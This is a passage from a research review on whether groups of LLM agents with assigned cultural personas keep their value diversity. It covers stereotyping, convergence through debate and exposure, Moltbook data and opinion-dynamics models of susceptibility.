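The Russian model did better with role-play, improving by 0.020, slightly more than GPT-5.4. But the models being compared differ in size and general ability as well as training. Jais and YandexGPT have about 8 billion parameters each, far fewer than a model such as Qwen3-235B. To find out what regional training adds, researchers would have to compare the same model before and after that training, or compare a regional model with a general one of similar size.

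Nguyen and Ahmad found no sign that regional models reflect regional values by default. Three Qwen models from China, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, fell in the self-expression half of the map, as did every Western model that could be placed. AceGPT, a model trained further on Arabic texts, refused to answer the question about national pride, so it had no valid position. When the researchers used the midpoint of the scale for the missing answer, purely as an illustration, the model fell closest to countries in East Asia and eastern Europe. All the questions were in English and none named a country, which may have put these models at a disadvantage.

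*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) found mixed support for giving a Chinese agent a Chinese model and an American agent an American one. On a questionnaire about moral foundations, personas steered a model's answers more easily towards those of people from its own country. On World Values Survey questions, the opposite was true on average, although asking in a persona's language helped models adopt that persona. So a model's country of origin is not a reliable basis for assigning it to an agent.

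None of these studies puts several regional models in a group and measures the group's diversity. Training directly on survey answers can reduce diversity, as Zhang, Xu and Zhang's single models lost nearly all of theirs when they learned from 14 countries at once. Training a separate model for each country would avoid this problem, because no model would have to compromise between countries. An experiment with such models would also need the control that uses one culture on several models, to separate the effect of cultural training from other differences.

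The evidence on language is somewhat more encouraging. Zhang and colleagues ran their simulated social network in each country's own language and in English, then compared the agents' votes with real survey results. The votes matched the survey more closely in the native language in 13 of 21 countries. If language made no difference, a result at least this good would occur about one time in five (own arithmetic), so the count alone is weak evidence. The size of the effects is more informative, because the largest gains were in languages with fewer texts online, most of them not written in the Latin alphabet. English gave the closer match only by small margins, and almost always in Spanish-speaking countries.

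The table for Wedgwood and colleagues' four prompts shows that language alone brought answers closer to people's for only one model. Language helped the agents in Zhang and colleagues' network more, perhaps because they also had a nationality and a full persona. Eriksson and colleagues found that local-language prompts can increase the differences between countries without making those differences more accurate.

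### Stereotypes

A designer could raise the agents' diversity score by telling them to be more Nigerian or more Dutch, but the objection is that this produces caricatures. Wedgwood and colleagues cite Durmus and colleagues (2023), who found that country prompts can lead models to give stereotyped justifications, and Wang and colleagues (2025), who argue that models used in place of human participants can misportray and flatten identity groups.

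One reply is that models currently understate differences between societies. Eriksson and colleagues tested four models with three prompts each, and all 12 combinations showed less variation between societies than the survey did. This answers the charge that models exaggerate differences in general, but a model that understates them on average can still exaggerate some. With the forecasting prompt, GPT-5.4 overstated support for gender equality in Argentina and Canada. It also predicted that people in Argentina and Colombia would be more optimistic about science than the world average, but they are less optimistic.

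Stereotypes can also be false connections between traits. A model told that someone opposes homosexuality may answer as if that person were conservative about everything. Abels and colleagues tested this by writing their descriptions in two ways. Some only stated the respondent's answer, while others also warned against wider conclusions, for example by noting that having voted doesn't make someone deeply interested in politics. The personas with these warnings predicted survey answers more accurately. This supports the objection, since the false connections existed and reduced accuracy, but it also shows that careful wording can weaken them.

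Personas drawn from many real respondents can also make a group more varied than a single persona of a typical Nigerian can, without widening the gaps between national averages. A sample of them can include devout and secular Nigerians, or supporters and opponents of abortion.

Two checks would show whether a stronger prompt has produced diversity or caricature. For each question, researchers could check whether the differences between agents are larger than those between the same countries in the survey, or run in the opposite direction. They could also compare how answers to different questions correlate among agents and among survey respondents, as *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* proposes. If religious agents are always conservative about work, immigration and politics, while religious people vary, the agents are following a stereotype even if every national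 average is correct.

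## Experiments and observations of agents that interact

The agents in the experiments described so far never saw one another's answers. In a debate or on a social network they would see them, and their differences could then shrink, stay the same or grow. If the differences shrink, it matters whether the agents compromise or most of them move towards one culture's position.

### Survey answers after social exposure

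Xu and colleagues tested social exposure, which means showing an agent the other agents' answers before it gives its own. They used the original five cultures and one model from each of the six families. The agents first answered separately, as in the main experiment. In the next round, each agent got every question again, along with the other four agents' previous answers, each labelled with its culture. For example, the Nigerian agent might have seen that the Brazilian agent answered 2 and the Chinese agent answered 4. Each agent then gave a new answer, and the procedure continued for five rounds.

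After one round, diversity had fallen in all six groups, by 1.27 points on average. If exposure made no difference, all six would fall about one time in 64 by this report's calculation, so the shared direction is unlikely to be due to chance. In later rounds, some groups, such as the one running on Claude Opus 4.7, stayed near the level they had reached after the first round. Many others kept losing diversity, with some ups and downs, and none returned to its starting level.

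The fall is small, about 4% of the average score of 28.75 for the 18 single-backbone groups. Those groups were already about 15 points below the human reference level before their agents interacted. Xu and colleagues conclude that scores from separate questionnaires may overestimate how diverse a group will be once its agents interact. That is probably true, but interaction added little to the shortfall in this experiment.

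Xu and colleagues had reason to consider the opposite outcome because of social identity theory, which the psychologists Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed. It holds that people draw part of their self-image from the groups they belong to. Meeting members of another group can strengthen people's attachment to their own group and sharpen the differences between the two. If agents behaved the same way, a Nigerian agent that sees answers labelled Brazilian and Chinese would become more distinctively Nigerian. The agents did not do this, but the experiment is a weak test of the theory because they saw only numbers and nothing in the task set the cultures against one another.

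The wording of the prompt may explain part of the fall. The prompt lists the other agents' answers, followed by the sentence "You may consider these answers before making your decision." A model that follows instructions will tend to give those answers some weight. Xu and colleagues did not test a version that shows the answers without this sentence, or one with an instruction to keep to the agent's own culture's view. The prompt also leaves out the agent's own previous answer, so the agent has no earlier opinion to defend, as a person would, and has only the short instruction that names its country.

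Measured diversity can also fall because agents answer more consistently. By the earlier formula, a group with the average score of 28.75 and a noise floor of 10 has a cultural diversity of about 27. If seeing the other answers halved the noise, the measured score would drop to √(27² + 5²) = 27.5, a fall of about 1.3 points, although the cultural differences had not changed (own calculation). This could happen if an agent that sometimes answers 2 and sometimes 3 always answers 2 after seeing three others choose it. Researchers could check whether the agents' typical positions had moved by asking every question several times, with and without showing the other answers, and comparing the most common responses.

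Alignment rose slightly in most groups after one round, which Xu and colleagues describe as a small improvement in cultural fidelity, but it showed no steady trend over five rounds. The initial rise may also have occurred because the agents became more alike. Even a group with no diversity left can have an alignment of about 72, so an agent that scores in the 60s can get closer to its own culture by moving towards the middle of the group, without adopting any more distinctively Nigerian or Brazilian values.

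### Personas in conversation

Atif and colleagues studied longer interactions between the personas they had built from real survey respondents. Their 1,238 agents held 3,895 conversations, about six per agent, using GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the small open model Gemma 4 E4B. They drew the length of each conversation at random around a mean of 15 turns, though their published statistics give an average of 9.6. They limited each reply to 30 words. Each agent's prompt stated its values outright, as a preference on each axis of the Inglehart-Welzel map.

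The researchers tested whether agents express their assigned values at first and whether they keep them. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, read each agent's conversations and rated the agent on five-step scales, such as one from strongly traditional through balanced to strongly secular. Fidelity measures whether the ratings for an agent's first two conversations match its assigned values. Under the strict test, an agent with a traditional persona passes only if Gemini rates it as leaning or strongly traditional. The lenient test also accepts "balanced". Drift is the share of agents whose rating over all their conversations differs from their rating for the first two.

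| Model | Fidelity, strict | Fidelity, lenient | Drift, strict | Drift, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 52.5% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 47.5% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 37.1% | 6.4% | 2.4% |

On every model, more than half of the agents failed the strict test, but few changed afterwards. Counting "balanced" ratings as passes raises Gemini's fidelity by only three points, so only a minority of its failures came from agents that had a clear persona but sounded undecided.

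An agent's conversational style was the most consistent predictor of failure. Instructions to be persuasive multiplied the odds of failing by about 3.3 with Gemini and Gemma and by 5.0 with GPT-4o. Atif and colleagues suggest that such instructions bring out generic arguments the model learned in training, which displace the persona's own values. Personas with a clear position on an axis were much less likely to fail than the baseline group, presumably the moderates. The paper describes the strict test only for personas with a clear position, so it is unclear how a moderate agent could pass.

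The mix of values in the whole population also changed. The table shows, for two of the possible profiles, the share of agents assigned that profile and the share the judge rated as having it over all their conversations.

| Profile | Assigned | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional, survival | 10.3% | 18.4% | 37.2% | 39.2% |
| Balanced on both axes | 19.8% | 13.0% | 7.7% | 6.6% |

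If two agents are drawn at random, the chance that both are traditional and survival-oriented rises from about 1% to about 14% with Gemini and 15% with Gemma (own arithmetic). But several combinations that were rare among the survey respondents, such as secular values with a survival orientation, also became more common, so the agents did not all converge on one outlook. Fewer agents held moderate positions, and more fit either one common profile or one of several unusual ones.

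Atif and colleagues write that repeated interaction can distort the distribution of values, but judging by their drift figures, most of the distortion came earlier. With GPT-4o, 12.8% of all agents had a traditional and balanced persona but were rated traditional and survival-oriented. Only 1.9% changed after their first two conversations, even under the strict test, so most of the 12.8% must have sounded survival-oriented from the start.

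The conversation topics may be part of the reason. Most of the 15 topics concern work and money, including crop prices, unemployment benefits, retail automation and the retirement age. Someone with moderate values may well talk about economic security when discussing unemployment benefits, and a judge could mistake this for a survival orientation. To check this, researchers could have survey respondents with known profiles discuss the same topics and give their conversations to the same judge. Atif and colleagues compared the agents' conversations with human ones for style and content, but not for values.

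### Personas without demographic details

Atif and colleagues also ran the simulation with 82 of the personas after removing all demographic details, leaving each agent only its assigned values. Strict fidelity was 71% with GPT-4o, 68.3% with Gemini and 39% with Gemma. The researchers conclude that demographic details such as age, religion and occupation can interfere with a persona's values. For example, a model may follow its associations with rural farm workers instead of the persona's stated preference.

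The 82 personas are not directly comparable with the full sample, because the researchers chose them to cover all combinations of values evenly. The judge often rated two profiles as something else: balanced on both axes, and traditional with balanced. These two profiles make up at least 41% of the full sample but only about 22% of an evenly divided one (own arithmetic). Fidelity could therefore be higher in the smaller sample even if the demographic details had no effect. A better comparison would use the scores the same 82 personas received with their demographic details included.

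With 82 agents, each percentage is uncertain by about ten points in either direction. That uncertainty could explain Gemma's rise from 32% to 39%, but not GPT-4o's from 44% to 71%. Strict drift was slightly higher without the details, at 3.7 to 8.5%, or only three to seven agents per model.

### The limits of the judge

All these results depend on a judge, Gemini 3 Flash, that agrees only moderately with people. Two human annotators from different cultural backgrounds rated 40 conversations, and the researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.41 against the two annotators together, 0.67 against one of them and 0.35 against the other. GPT-5.2 scored only 0.10, so the researchers did not use it as the main judge. They treat their percentages as approximate and put more weight on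 the contrast between frequent early failure and rare later drift.

The method also explains part of that contrast. Random errors by the judge make agents look less faithful than they are. The judge gives both ratings in a single response, which encourages consistency, whereas two independent ratings of an unchanged agent would often differ and make drift look more common. The later rating also covers the whole history, about a third of which is the first two conversations. The prompt for each turn states that values are "deeply ingrained" and need time and repeated engagement to change. The true rate of drift could be noticeably higher than the reported one, though it would have to be many times higher to match the rate of early failures.

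### How the two studies fit together

Xu and colleagues found a fall in diversity in every group they tested, while Atif and colleagues found that few agents changed. The two results are compatible because when every agent moves slightly toward the middle, all the distances in a group shrink, but few agents cross from one broad label to another. Suppose agents are spread evenly over a scale from 0 to 100, divided into five labels of equal width. If every agent moves 4.4% of the way to the middle, all the distances shrink by 4.4%, roughly the relative fall that Xu and colleagues measured. An agent at 90 moves to 88.2 and keeps its label. Only about 3.7% of the agents change label (own calculation), which is within the range of strict drift in the conversations.

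The studies also observed different behaviour. A survey includes direct questions about religion, abortion and immigration, so a change of view on any of these subjects affects the score. In conversations about irrigation or retail jobs, an agent may never mention religion, so a judge could not detect a change in its view on that subject. But the agents in the conversations exchanged arguments and stored memories, while those in the survey saw only one another's numbers. The prompts differed too. In one study, researchers invited agents to consider other answers, and in the other, they reminded agents that values are slow to change. Each wording favours the result that the researchers found.

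In both studies, the agents lost more value diversity before they interacted than through interacting. A designer with limited time will therefore probably gain more from checking which values each agent expresses before the group meets than from restricting how much the agents see of one another. The agents interacted for only five rounds of answers or about six short conversations, so this may not hold for agents that interact for months. Neither study measured susceptibility, which is how far an agent's expressed value moves when its peers' average expressed value moves by one unit.

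### Which culture agents move towards

When the distance between two agents shrinks, diversity scores don't show which agent moved. A Thai and an American agent could each have moved halfway, or the Thai agent could have adopted the American position. *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined the direction of movement in negotiations between pairs of agents.

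Researchers trained a separate agent for each of eight countries: China, Denmark, Iraq, Mexico, Russia, Spain, Thailand and the United States. They generated about 150,000 open-ended questions and answers covering every World Values Survey question, in proportion to the options people had chosen. If 30% of Thai respondents had picked an option, about 30% of the Thai examples for that question expressed it. Pairs of agents then followed three procedures to discuss 457 contentious questions adapted from the World Values Survey and the Pew Global Attitudes Survey.

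In the simplest procedure, called consultancy, each agent states its view and then revises it to take account of the other culture's needs, without any real exchange. In the debate, both agents see the previous arguments and reply at the same time, until each endorses the other's position or they reach the maximum number of rounds. The third procedure is a negotiation game in which each agent starts with a few guidelines that express its culture's core values, such as respect for national sovereignty. The agents score every proposal by a weighted sum:

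utility = 5 × consistency + 5 × acceptance + 2 × novelty

Consistency is how similar a proposal's text is to the agent's original guideline. Acceptance is the proposal's average similarity to the other agent's guidelines, weighted by each one's current weight, and novelty penalises repetition of the agent's own earlier proposals. In every round, the software finds a Nash equilibrium, a pair of weightings where neither agent can do better by changing only its own. Each agent then drafts new guidelines in response to the other's current weighting and adds the best one if that would raise the agent's utility. The negotiation ends when neither agent has a guideline to add. In one example, agents for the English-speaking and African-Islamic cultures both gave the most weight to respect for sovereignty (0.62 and 0.61) and less to other values, such as human rights.

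The researchers plotted how far the final positions of the American and Thai agents lay from their starting positions. The positions stayed near where they began under consultancy, moved towards the American pole in debate, and ended roughly the same distance from both poles in the negotiation game. Zhang, Chen and colleagues attribute the debate result to a Western bias that models acquire in training and return to when they interact.

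This explanation fits the finding by Eriksson and colleagues that, when no society is named, most models' answers are closest to their own portrayal of the United States. A Thai agent that gradually loses the effect of its cultural training would then sound more American whoever its partner was. But the plot covers only one pair of countries, so it cannot distinguish a return to the model's default from a tendency to yield to the American agent. The researchers ran negotiations for seven of the 28 possible pairs, including Spain with Thailand and Russia with Mexico. If agents in those two pairs also moved towards American positions, the cause would have to be the model rather than the partner.

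Other measurements in the study support the plot less well. The researchers coded each agent's first and last statements on Schwartz's ten values. The share of codes that stayed the same averaged 56.4% for the game and 50.0% for both consultancy and debate. If consultancy leaves agents near their starting positions while debate pulls them towards one side, agents should keep more of their values in consultancy than in debate. Either the coding is too unreliable to detect the movement, or the plot exaggerates it.

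The researchers also report an acceptance score of 83.9% for the game, compared with 38.9% for consultancy and 41.0% for debate. The score is based on perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. The printed formula divides the final gap between the two agents' perplexities by the initial gap, so a higher score would mean that more of the gap remained. But Zhang, Chen and colleagues treat higher scores as better, so they may have used a different formula.

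The game's balanced outcome is also unsurprising, because its utility gives equal weight to staying close to one's own text and moving towards the other side's. Still, the result shows that the rules of an exchange can change the positions agents reach, so a designer who wants a fair compromise can choose rules that favour one instead of relying on open debate.

A fair compromise may also reduce diversity. Two agents that meet halfway end up as alike as two that both adopt the American position. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained agents further on the results of their negotiations, the agents moved closer together on the Inglehart-Welzel map, and both moved towards the traditional pole. This convergence is useful for drafting a joint statement, but a disadvantage if the same agents later have to represent separate populations.

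The evidence also does not show that agents always move towards the same culture's values. In the conversations by Atif and colleagues, the judge increasingly placed agents at the survival end of the map, whereas the United States lies towards self-expression. The choice of topics could explain that result, and most of the change seems to have happened before the agents had influenced one another. The risk that debate moves agents towards American values is therefore plausible, but the evidence for it so far comes mainly from one pair of countries and one research group.

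### Agreement without instruction

Agents may converge even without instructions to agree or consider other views. In *The Social Laboratory* (Reza, 2025), pairs of agents debated 362 topics from Change My View, an online forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Both ran on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. One was an analyst who relied on evidence and aimed at the truth, and the other was an ethicist who focused on values and aimed to persuade. A third agent served as a neutral moderator.

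Reza measured how similar the agents' final positions were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity was 0.880 after three rounds and 0.892 after seven. The arguments also became less varied after the opening round. Reza concludes from this that the models have an innate tendency to seek consensus.

The similarity scores are hard to interpret without knowing how high two opposing positions on the same topic would score. Schaeffer and colleagues showed, for other text, that responses to the same request often score high even when their ideas differ. Three of Reza's debates illustrate the problem.

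| Topic | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abolishing US airport security | 0.715 | 0.952 | 1.000 |
| A racist claim about Detroit | 0.859 | 0.992 | 0.993 |
| Ideology in film criticism | 0.793 | 0.726 | 0.770 |

Reza chose the last debate as an example of polarisation, but its final similarity was 0.770, only 0.11 below the average that is supposed to show consensus. Similarity in the Detroit debate was already 0.859 after one round, probably because the model's training leads any persona to reject such a claim. The airport debate is better evidence of convergence because similarity rose from 0.715 to 1.000.

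A second experiment shows that agreement depends on the roles. Reza used gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to run debates on 100 topics between pairs of contrarian agents. With a neutral moderator, many debates ended with similarities between 0.3 and 0.7. Fewer ended that far apart when the moderator was told to build consensus. Only the moderator's role changed between these two sets of debates, so the comparison is sound. Comparing the contrarians with the earlier pairs is less reliable because the model and the number of rounds also differed.

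None of these agents represented a culture. The experiments suggest that agents can converge without being asked to, and that personas that favour disagreement can counteract this. A designer could tell cultural agents to keep their positions, but the agents might then disagree for the sake of it, including on questions where people from the two countries agree.

### Agents on a public network

Moltbook, the social network for agents, offers evidence from outside the laboratory. It opened in late January 2026 and, like the discussion site Reddit, has posts, comments, votes and communities for particular topics. Most of its agents also work elsewhere as personal assistants or programming tools, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), and their owners can choose whether to link them to a human account. Meta has acquired the network, according to a March Reuters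 report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026).

The number of registered agents soon exceeded two million, but it is a poor measure of activity. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments and found about 185,000 active agents. It also notes continuing disputes about how the site verifies agents and whether people are posting there themselves.

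Li, Li and Zhou (2026) ran the most direct test of convergence in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*. They used software to turn each post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar content lie close together. They split the posts of every agent with at least ten into an earlier and a later half, and checked whether the average position of the later half was closer to the average of the whole site. Agents were as likely to move away from the site's average as towards it, and their movements had no common direction.

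Li and colleagues also tested whether feedback and contact affected what agents posted. They divided each agent's history into blocks of posts and compared the best and worst rated posts in one block with the posts in the next. Agents did not move towards the content that had earned votes, and the results looked the same when they shuffled the votes at random. Commenting on a post did not make an agent's own later posts more similar to it. Across the site, the average content of a day's posts soon became stable, while individual posts remained varied.

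This stability may simply be because the agents rarely hold a conversation. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, followed 148,335 agents for the network's first month. Almost two-thirds of posts received no comments, only 2.9% of the pairs they examined commented on each other, and 85.6% of agents took part in just one community. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) also questions whether the activity amounts to social interaction, because it contains so little sustained exchange. In the exposure experiment, by contrast, every agent received all the other agents' answers to every question. The lack of convergence on Moltbook therefore does not contradict the fall that Xu and colleagues found.

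Feng and colleagues did find some common patterns. In 130 of 189 larger communities, a language model identified at least one clear type of recurring post. When posts from a token-trading scheme flooded the site, agents in other communities complained about them. The scheme accounted for 57% of all posts in the data and 96% of those on one day in February, so some of the uniformity comes from agents repeating a mechanical format rather than from a shared outlook.

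The agents' descriptions of themselves poorly predicted what they wrote. Feng and colleagues measured how similar each post was to its author's description and compared the result with random pairings of posts and descriptions. Only 5.8% of posts scored above the 95th percentile of the random pairings, barely more than the 5% expected by chance. For comments, the figure was 11%. Among agents active for at least a week, average similarity fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 over the first seven days.

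The two Moltbook studies reach different conclusions about how feedback affects agents. Feng and colleagues report that agents post more after their most popular post, and that their later posts match their self-descriptions less, which they interpret as drift caused by social rewards. But the match declined over the first week anyway, so later posts would tend to match less well even if votes had no effect. Li and colleagues handle this problem better by comparing the real votes with shuffled ones, and they found no influence on content. Their analysis does not contradict the finding that popular agents post more often.

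These findings concern the topics agents write about and do not measure their values. The software can rate two posts that take opposite sides on religion as similar because they share a subject. An agent that switches from programming to poetry seems to have changed a great deal, although its values may be the same. Moltbook's agents also had no assigned cultures. Only 38.7% of the agents in Feng and colleagues' data had a self-description, and these descriptions served as statements of interests. Data from the network therefore cannot show whether Nigerian and Brazilian agents grow more alike in public.

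Li and colleagues posted questions on Moltbook about its most influential members and read the agents' replies. Researchers could test directly whether agents' values converge by posting World Values Survey questions in the same way and repeating them some months later. To study cultural differences, they would also need agents whose countries they knew, for example because the owners had agreed to take part.

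## How one agent's values reach the others

How much diversity a group loses through contact depends largely on its agents' susceptibility, written β. If a Nigerian agent's rating of tradition rises by half a point whenever the other agents' average rises by one point, its β is 0.5.

### An averaging model

In 1974, the statistician Morris DeGroot described groups in which everyone repeatedly averages the opinions around them. Under mild conditions, such a group reaches complete agreement. In 1990, Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added to this model a permanent pull towards each person's initial opinion. *Opinion Dynamics* (2025), an overview of such models, treats the initial opinion as private and fixed, and the changing opinion as the one the person expresses. A cultural agent's initial opinion is the answer it gives alone, from its instructions.

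In the general form, which *Opinion Dynamics with Highly Oscillating Opinions* (2025) uses, an agent can give some peers more weight than others. With equal weights, the rule is:

x_i(t+1) = (1 − β) × x_i(0) + β × (average of the other agents' values in round t)

Now take two agents, i and j, from a group of N. Their peers are the same except that i sees j and j sees i. Their peer averages therefore differ by the gap between the two agents divided by N − 1, in the opposite direction. If D(t) is the gap in round t, subtracting one agent's rule from the other's gives:

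D(t+1) = (1 − β) × D(0) − β/(N − 1) × D(t)

After one round, the gap is 1 − β − β/(N − 1) times its initial size. It stops changing when D(t+1) equals D(t), at (1 − β)/(1 + β/(N − 1)) times its initial size. With five agents and a β of 0.5, these factors are 0.375 and 0.444. The gap first drops below its final size because, in round one, each agent reacts to peers that have not moved yet. Every gap on every question shrinks by the same factor, so pairwise diversity does too. Because each agent stays tied to its own culture, the group stops well short of full agreement.

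Agents may also differ in β. *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) restates a general result for groups whose members are all connected, directly or through others. If the members keep some tie to their initial opinions, the group settles at a fixed weighted mix of those opinions. Members that move less have more weight. Suppose a Brazilian agent starts at 0 with a β of 0.3, a Chinese agent starts at 100 with a β of 0.6, and they see only each other. They settle at about 15 and 49, so their average falls from 50 to 32 (own calculation). If the two agents run on different models, the choice of models can determine which culture the group moves towards.

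### Measured susceptibility

In *ValueFlow*, Liu, Liu and Shen (2026) measured β for 56 values from Schwartz's questionnaire, such as equality, wealth and respect for tradition. They wrote ten yes-or-no questions for each value, such as whether everyone should have the same opportunities in society. An agent read five other agents' answers and then wrote its own in up to 50 words. An AI judge scored each answer from 0 (a clear no) to 10 (a clear yes), and the researchers reversed the scores for questions where a yes meant rejecting the value.

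The researchers made some of the five other agents strongly favour or strongly oppose the value, in 11 settings. They then fitted a straight line, with slope β, to the agent's score and its peers' average score. The table gives each model's average β over the 56 values and the share of diversity that a group of five would keep in the averaging model (own calculation).

| Model | Average β | Kept after one round | Kept once settled |
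|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.61 | 24% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.56 | 30% | 38% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.45 | 44% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 0.41 | 49% | 54% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.32 | 59% | 62% |

β differs more between values than between models. On Qwen3-8B, it was about 1 for preserving one's public image and for detachment from worldly concerns. It averaged 0.45 for values about the welfare of others and nature, and about 0.61 for the other broad groups of values. Values linked to tradition averaged 0.68, which suggests that contact could reduce disagreements about tradition especially fast. But conformity values averaged 0.48, and they were the only ones that Fischer and Schwartz found to vary in the way shared national meanings would predict.

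The ranking of individual values is only moderately stable. When the researchers wrote new questions for the same values, the new β scores had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the old ones. The judge is less of a concern, since its scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with those of human annotators.

Some of the measured susceptibility is a response to confident language. For ten of the values, Liu and colleagues ran a control in which the other agents sounded very confident but had no instruction to favour or oppose the value. The agent's score ranged over 1.9 points, compared with 6.1 when the others argued for or against the value. By simple subtraction, roughly two-thirds of the movement is a response to the values themselves.

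Instructions also affect β. Agents told to give high weight to others' views generally had a higher β than agents told to put their own stance first, though for some values the instruction made little difference. β also rose when the five other agents had different backgrounds, such as different countries and fields of work, even though their average score was about the same. One possible reason is that agreement among agents with different backgrounds looks like independent evidence. If so, a group of agents from five cultures would be more open to influence than a group of near copies. The evidence for both effects comes only from Qwen3-8B.

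### A much weaker pull in the survey experiment

When Xu and colleagues showed cultural agents one another's survey answers, diversity fell only 1.27 points from about 30 in the first round. In the averaging model with five agents, this 4.2% fall implies a susceptibility β of about 0.034 (own estimate). Correcting for the noise floor raises the estimate to between 0.04 and 0.05, but β could be close to zero if the agents merely became more consistent. The central estimate is about a tenth of the lowest average susceptibility in *ValueFlow*. At the susceptibilities *ValueFlow* reports, the groups would have lost roughly 12 to 23 points.

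The most convincing explanation is that the agents had different tasks. In the survey experiment, a Nigerian agent had to give the typical Nigerian answer, and the other answers were labeled as coming from foreign cultures. A Brazilian agent's answer of 2 is hardly evidence about Nigeria. The agents in *ValueFlow* answered general questions about how to live, where other people's reasons are relevant, and their prompt told them to examine the other answers and then give an updated one. They also read written answers instead of bare numbers. Researchers could test this explanation by removing the country labels from the survey experiment, or by adding a sentence of reasoning to each number.

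Another difference is that the peers in *ValueFlow* often held extreme positions, while those in the survey experiment gave ordinary answers. If the response is linear, β should be the same for mild and extreme peers. Liu and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.55 between β scores from their weaker and stronger settings. The values therefore kept roughly the same order, but this doesn't show that the agents responded equally strongly in both settings.

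Answer scales with few steps can also hide small movements. If an agent firmly holds position 2 and has a β of 0.4, its answer rounds to a different number only when its peers average more than 1.25 steps away. In a typical group, an agent is about 0.7 steps from its peers' average on four-option questions and about 2 steps away on ten-point questions (own estimate). Rounding could therefore block most movement on four-option questions but not on ten-point ones. Since ten-point questions have far more weight in the diversity score, rounding probably explains only a small part of the gap.

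The cultural instruction, repeated to the agents in every round, may also have kept their views from changing. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (Probine, Bayiz and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence against this. The researchers gave each of 30 agents a stance on climate change, vaccines or gun control and reminded it of that stance before every post. The agents replied to one another's posts on randomly generated networks. The researchers then estimated how much each agent's next opinion depended on its current opinion, its neighbours' opinions, its initial stance and a default opinion shared by all agents on the same model.

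The initial stance had a weight of at most 0.04, even with constant reminders, and neighbours had weights between 0.004 and 0.17. The current opinion took up 0.60 to 0.70 of the total weight, which only determines how fast opinions change, so these weights can't be compared directly with β. Excluding the current opinion, neighbours account for 1 to 49% of the remaining weight and the initial stance for at most 12% (own arithmetic). The rest is a pull towards the shared default, which was strong for every model and topic.

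Probine and colleagues used the same procedure throughout, but the neighbours' share ranged from below the survey experiment's estimate, for Llama 3.1 on gun control, to well within the range in *ValueFlow*, for Gemma 3 on the same topic. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) put five agents that differed only in their initial stances into dialogue and found susceptibilities from 0.82 for GPT-4o mini to 0.98 for Mistral Large, though its model of opinion dynamics fitted Mistral Large poorly. Susceptibility therefore seems to depend on the combination of language model, topic and form of exchange, so a figure from one setting is a poor guide to another.

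The pull towards a default weakens the averaging model's reassuring conclusion, because a default shared by all agents erases the differences that ties to their own cultures would preserve. With the weights that Probine and colleagues estimated, at most about 12% of the initial differences would survive in a fully connected group (own calculation).

That figure is uncertain, because adding the default to the model improved its predictions of the average opinion but hardly changed its predictions of the spread. The default may also partly reflect the software that turned posts into numbers. Developers may have trained models towards a particular view on the three topics, as the researchers suggest for vaccines. Models probably have a weaker default on many survey questions, such as those about the importance of leisure.

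### Norms that lock in

In the averaging model, no opinion moves beyond the range of the initial ones, and agents that stay partly attached to different initial opinions never agree completely. But when agents must choose between separate options, a small majority can grow until nobody chooses the alternative. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, explains this with spin models, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Each atom in a magnet points up or down and tends to line up with its neighbours, while heat disturbs it at random. In a debate, an agent's choice is like an atom's direction, conformity is like the attraction between neighbours, and the model's sampling temperature is like heat. A bias the agents already have acts like a weak outside magnetic field.

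Let m be the balance of opinion between two options, from −1 (everyone chooses one) through 0 (an even split) to 1 (everyone chooses the other). Leaving out random fluctuations, the balance changes from round to round as follows:

m(t+1) = tanh[(λz × m(t) + b) / T]

Here λ is the strength of conformity, z the number of other agents that each agent sees, b the bias and T the temperature. The function tanh leaves small numbers almost unchanged and keeps large ones between −1 and 1. The outcome depends mainly on whether λz/T is above 1. Suppose there is no bias and 55% of the agents choose the first option, so m is 0.10. If λz/T is 2, m grows to 0.20, 0.38, 0.64 and 0.85 over four rounds. If it is 0.5, m shrinks to 0.05 and then 0.025 (own example). A slight bias matters because it usually determines which option starts with a majority. In groups of three to ten agents, chance makes the threshold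 less sharp.

Okawa tested this on 11 models with questions that have no right answer, such as choosing between two neutral symbols or assigning a task to Jane or John. At low temperatures, even a weak individual bias could grow into near-complete consensus within a few rounds. In a more realistic task, ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents proposing investment portfolios at low temperatures also converged, settling on American assets within one or two rounds.

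Conformity does not explain every such consensus. On the task with Jane and John, Okawa estimated strongly positive conformity for DeepSeek V3 but negative conformity for the GPT models, which means a majority pushed GPT agents slightly away from its view. If groups of GPT agents still reach a one-sided result, their shared bias must be the cause.

Mixing models reduced the one-sidedness. Okawa formed groups of three agents from GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3 and varied the bias. The final balance ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 when all three agents ran on the same model, compared with −0.5 to 0.2 in mixed groups. But these figures are averages over 20 runs. If half the groups unanimously chose one option and half chose the other, the average would be 0 even though no group contained any disagreement. Opposite biases in a mixed group would also partly cancel out even if the agents never interacted.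 The result is good evidence that mixing weakens a consistent bias, but weaker evidence that it preserves disagreement within each group.

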